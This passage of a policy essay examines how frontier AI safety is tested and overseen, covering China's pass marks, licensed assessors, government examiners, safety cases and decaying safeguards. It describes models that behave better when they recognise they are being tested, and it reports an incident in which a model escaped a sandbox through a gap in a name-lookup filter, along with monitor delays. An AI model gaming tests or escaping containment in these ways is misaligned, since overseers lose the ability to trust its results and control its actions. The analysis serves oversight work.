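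Those models were more dangerous when they classified their surroundings as a simulation, perhaps because attacking was their assigned task there. A model that had learned to satisfy inspectors would probably show the opposite pattern, behaving better in tests than in real use. Regulators should worry more about this kind of model, because its test results would look reassuring.

Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 90 per cent of 3,000 tests, and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 tests show how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which allows 100,000 failures in 10 million tasks. If the model recognises every test, the results set no bound. Testers cannot simply correct for this, because they rarely know what share of the tests the model recognised.

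Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from records of real work. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Monitoring real use avoids this problem because there is no test to recognise, but it detects failures only after they have begun.

### China's pass marks

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the EU Code sets a maximum failure rate for a safeguard. China has set some maximum failure rates for public generative-AI services in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but its drafters intended it for use when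 providers register their services with the authorities. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped write it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The document lists 31 types of risk. A provider compiles a bank of questions that covers all of them and two more banks that test when the model refuses. The provider has to update all three banks at least once a month.

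| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all of them |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

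The 90 per cent mark is in the main text of the standard. The sample sizes and the refusal marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference", so they have less force.

Pairing the two refusal tests is a good idea because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the questions it should refuse but fail every question it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health, which a nervous provider might otherwise train its model to avoid.

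A 90 per cent mark, which allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, is less lenient than it looks. The test applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, and the standard separately requires providers to screen what users type and to suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The questions are also supposed to be about risky subjects, so a model that fails 10 per cent of them would fail a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

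A pass shows that the model met the required marks on these questions at the time of the test. If the questions are drawn from a large bank, a model that gives bad answers 11 per cent of the time would pass by luck about one time in six. The provider could reduce that uncertainty by asking more questions.

The average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. Promoting terrorism is one of 17 risk types for which the refusal bank must contain at least 20 questions. If only 20 of the bank's 500 questions concern terrorism, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would pass with a refusal rate of 96 per cent. The same model could also pass the content test, because terrorism might account for only 50 of the 2,000 questions in that test's bank. A separate pass mark for each type of risk would fix this, though it would need larger samples.

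A provider may also have trained its model on questions much like those in the test. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again, but its testing provisions do not require the provider to keep some questions back for the final test. A model can learn to refuse familiar questions without becoming any safer on new ones, so an outside examiner with a secret set of questions would learn more about the model's safety than the provider does.

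The standard's biggest gap is in the subjects it covers. None of the 31 types concerns loss of control, so a model could meet every pass mark and still break out of a sandbox. None specifically mentions cyberattacks or biological weapons either, though the general entries on national security, terrorism and illegal content might cover some such requests. Providers must monitor for prompt injection and other attacks, but the standard sets no pass mark for resisting them.

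The list of harms begins with violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state or harming the national image. The same calculation can measure how well a model censors political speech or withholds a recipe for a poison. Proposals for numerical pass marks elsewhere are therefore likely to cause as much argument over which harms to list as over the percentages.

It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. In an introductory note, CSET doubts that the more stringent measures are enforceable, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and companies release models rapidly. Still, a provider, a regulator and a critic can agree on whether a result passes, which they cannot do when the requirement is "appropriate" mitigation.

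### Private assessors

A developer that writes its own tests has an interest in making them easy. ARI, the advocacy group that criticised the FRONTIER Act, says each of the three leading American developers has walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Most American proposals therefore involve outsiders, but they differ on whether those should be private firms or government officials.

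The FRONTIER Act relies on private firms, which it calls independent verification organisations. According to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), each very large developer would have to retain one for "ongoing assessment" of its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the July bill, counts roughly five such developers.

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an assessor seeking a licence would submit a plan covering its test methods, how they will keep up with the technology, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and its procedure for prescribing corrections. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding that the assessor is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels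 of risk mitigation. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on these decisions.

That is a demanding standard, because nobody yet has a method that can meet it. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly objected that OpenAI's own proposal for a federal law depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. If officials took the word "ensure" literally, they would license nobody, but a loose reading could let them license firms whose tests prove little.

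The bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short. The assessor could keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had not carried it out. This gives assessors a good reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness so that whatever goes wrong later is somewhere in the report. The important warnings might then be hard to find.

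An assessor would have only about five possible customers, so losing one would mean losing a large part of its market. The July bill would require assessors to disclose where their money comes from, but disclosure does not make a small firm less dependent on a large client. Accountants are familiar with this problem. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

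### Government examiners and hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal hosted by the Washington Sun, would put federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still in development. The proposal compares this to federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons factories. The examiners would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

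They would work from a common scale of hazard levels. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish it. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A laboratory can handle a harmless strain of *E. coli* at biosafety level 1 with basic precautions such as washing hands, but work with the Ebola virus requires level 4, with sealed rooms and either air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets. The proposal's supporters most want to copy the rule that a laboratory can't decide for itself that Ebola is a level 1 organism.

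AI models are much harder to sort by danger. Inspectors can weigh the radioactive material in a building, and a virus in a freezer stays the same virus. A model's apparent danger depends on how well testers question it, and can increase after release if someone fine-tunes it or gives it new tools. If the model detects that it is being tested, testers may place it at too low a level. Loss of control is especially hard to grade. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating its probability step by step, as analysts have begun to do for cyberattacks, but decided against it. There is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case to count, and no mature test of a model's tendency to cause one.

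A rough scale could still help by stopping two companies with similar models from choosing very different safeguards. The proposal would also have officials test the levels against real incidents. For example, they could check whether the scale, applied before July, would have rated OpenAI's models dangerous enough to require a stronger sandbox than the one they escaped from.

Several bills now combine these elements in different ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The table adds the unsigned proposal.

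| Proposal | Who examines | What they apply | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (July text) | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for a federal licence | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Commerce Secretary can block release |
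| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside the companies | Government hazard levels | None stated |

Government examiners do not depend on the developer for their income, and they can look at a model before the company has committed to a release date. But their presence guarantees little. Federal examiners were working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it. Examiners who work inside a company for years can come to see its problems the way its staff do. The government would also have to hire people whom the developers can pay far more.

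Some critics would add that examiners with full access give an administration another way to pressure companies it dislikes. Limiting the examiners to national security is meant to prevent this, but officials can interpret that term broadly, as the Trump administration recently did when it tried to label Anthropic a security risk.

ARI (2026) proposes that government examiners first apply binding federal standards to each developer's framework, with private verifiers assisting them only once there is "a robust market that can resist capture". This answers Khan's objection better than the FRONTIER Act does, because officials could develop methods before a private market came to depend on them. It would also require the government to build a large technical staff quickly, and the SAFE AI Act, which takes a similar approach, would postpone most of its measures for 18 months.

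The White House has moved faster but has published less detail. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the text. If a company says its model has passed, outsiders cannot tell what the test was. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies may meet that deadline, but auditors who start in late December will have no agreed standard to audit against.

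An auditor could already check whether a company kept its promises, but ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, also want standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. They asked for both in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, pointing out that under developers' recent voluntary promises of transparency, the companies decide how much to reveal.

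### The case for letting a model run

Examiners need some way to connect hundreds of separate test results to a decision. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often use a safety case. It has a claim, an argument for why the claim should be true, and evidence for each step of the argument. A short one for a model in training might look like this:

- **Claim:** During training, the model cannot send anything to the public internet.
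- **Argument:** The model can reach only the training network. Every route out of that network passes through one filter, which blocks all outside addresses.
- **Evidence:** A map of the network, a copy of the filter's settings, and a record of 3,000 failed attempts to get a message out.

A reviewer can now look for specific flaws. The map might omit a connection, or the testers might have tried ordinary web requests 3,000 times and never tried the system that looks up website names. The 3/*n* rule helps little here, because a capable model would search for a way out instead of trying routes at random.

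OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, describes them as part of a system that requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The weakness in the example is similar to the one that led to the company's September pause. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but a gap in the filter on name lookups showed that it could.

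That episode can be used to argue for or against safety cases. The document did not prevent the breach, and it may have made people more confident than they should have been. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it was clear which part of the argument had failed and that the conclusion no longer held.

Critics usually say that a developer writing a safety case starts from the conclusion it wants. In 2006, a year after its safety case was completed, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. They had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire.

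Defenders reply that the people who build a system know it best and should have to explain why it is safe, as long as someone else decides whether to believe them. Britain's offshore oil industry works this way. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators to write a safety case for each installation and have a regulator accept it. OpenAI has no regulator to convince, so it both writes its safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. Licensed assessors or resident examiners could make that decision instead, and a written argument would be a much better starting point for them than a set of test scores.

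A reviewer can also demand that the company submit the best case that the model is unsafe alongside its case that the model is safe, perhaps by paying a separate team to write it. This costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it would at least counter the habit of looking only for evidence that supports release.

### Safeguards that decay

A safety case describes a system at the time of writing. Suppose it relies on staff reading every alert from a monitoring system, and in January there are 50 alerts a day. By June the company runs far more agents, there are 5,000 alerts a day, and the same staff read only one in a hundred. The argument no longer holds, even though nobody has broken a rule or switched anything off.

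Carlucci and colleagues looked for problems of this kind in June 2026. Working from public documents, they described a typical frontier developer that lets AI agents write code for its own systems, and applied three methods from other dangerous industries. The first is to check whether published plans name someone for each safety task. The second is to treat the company as a set of control loops, in which a person or program gives orders and receives information back, and to look for ways each loop could fail. The third is to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous situation without any single failure.

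They found that routine variation can gradually weaken safeguards in two ways. A safeguard can lose its calibration, so it no longer matches what the model can do. Safeguards can also lose their independence, so one mistake defeats several of them. For instance, a company might have one model write code and another review it. If it later replaces both with versions of the same new model, they may well share the same blind spots, and the review would then catch fewer errors than the company assumed in its safety case.

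Delay can make a working safeguard useless too. Carlucci and colleagues cite a monitoring delay of 30 minutes in the public record and question whether that is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. A test of the monitor alone might show that it flags every dangerous action, even though the damage would be done before anyone read the first flag.

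They recommend adding ongoing checks that controls still work in daily operation. A developer could give each piece of evidence an expiry date and state what would invalidate it sooner, such as a new model, a new tool or more alerts than the staff can read. The Chinese standard has a simple version of this. It requires providers to refresh their question banks every month and reassess a model after an important update. For an agent, the developer could plant harmless violations in real work at random times and record how often and how quickly the monitors catch them.

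Carlucci and colleagues present their findings as exploratory. They had no access to any company's internal records, and other analysts might draw the control loops differently. An examiner can still use their method to find gaps in the public documents and ask the company about them.

One of those questions is who can act on a bad test result. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to expand the use of a model before an audit was complete, but none with authority to cut it back. Nor do the documents name anyone responsible for pausing or restricting a model. If a monthly check shows that a safeguard has stopped working, the result won't protect anyone unless someone has both the authority and the duty to withdraw the model.
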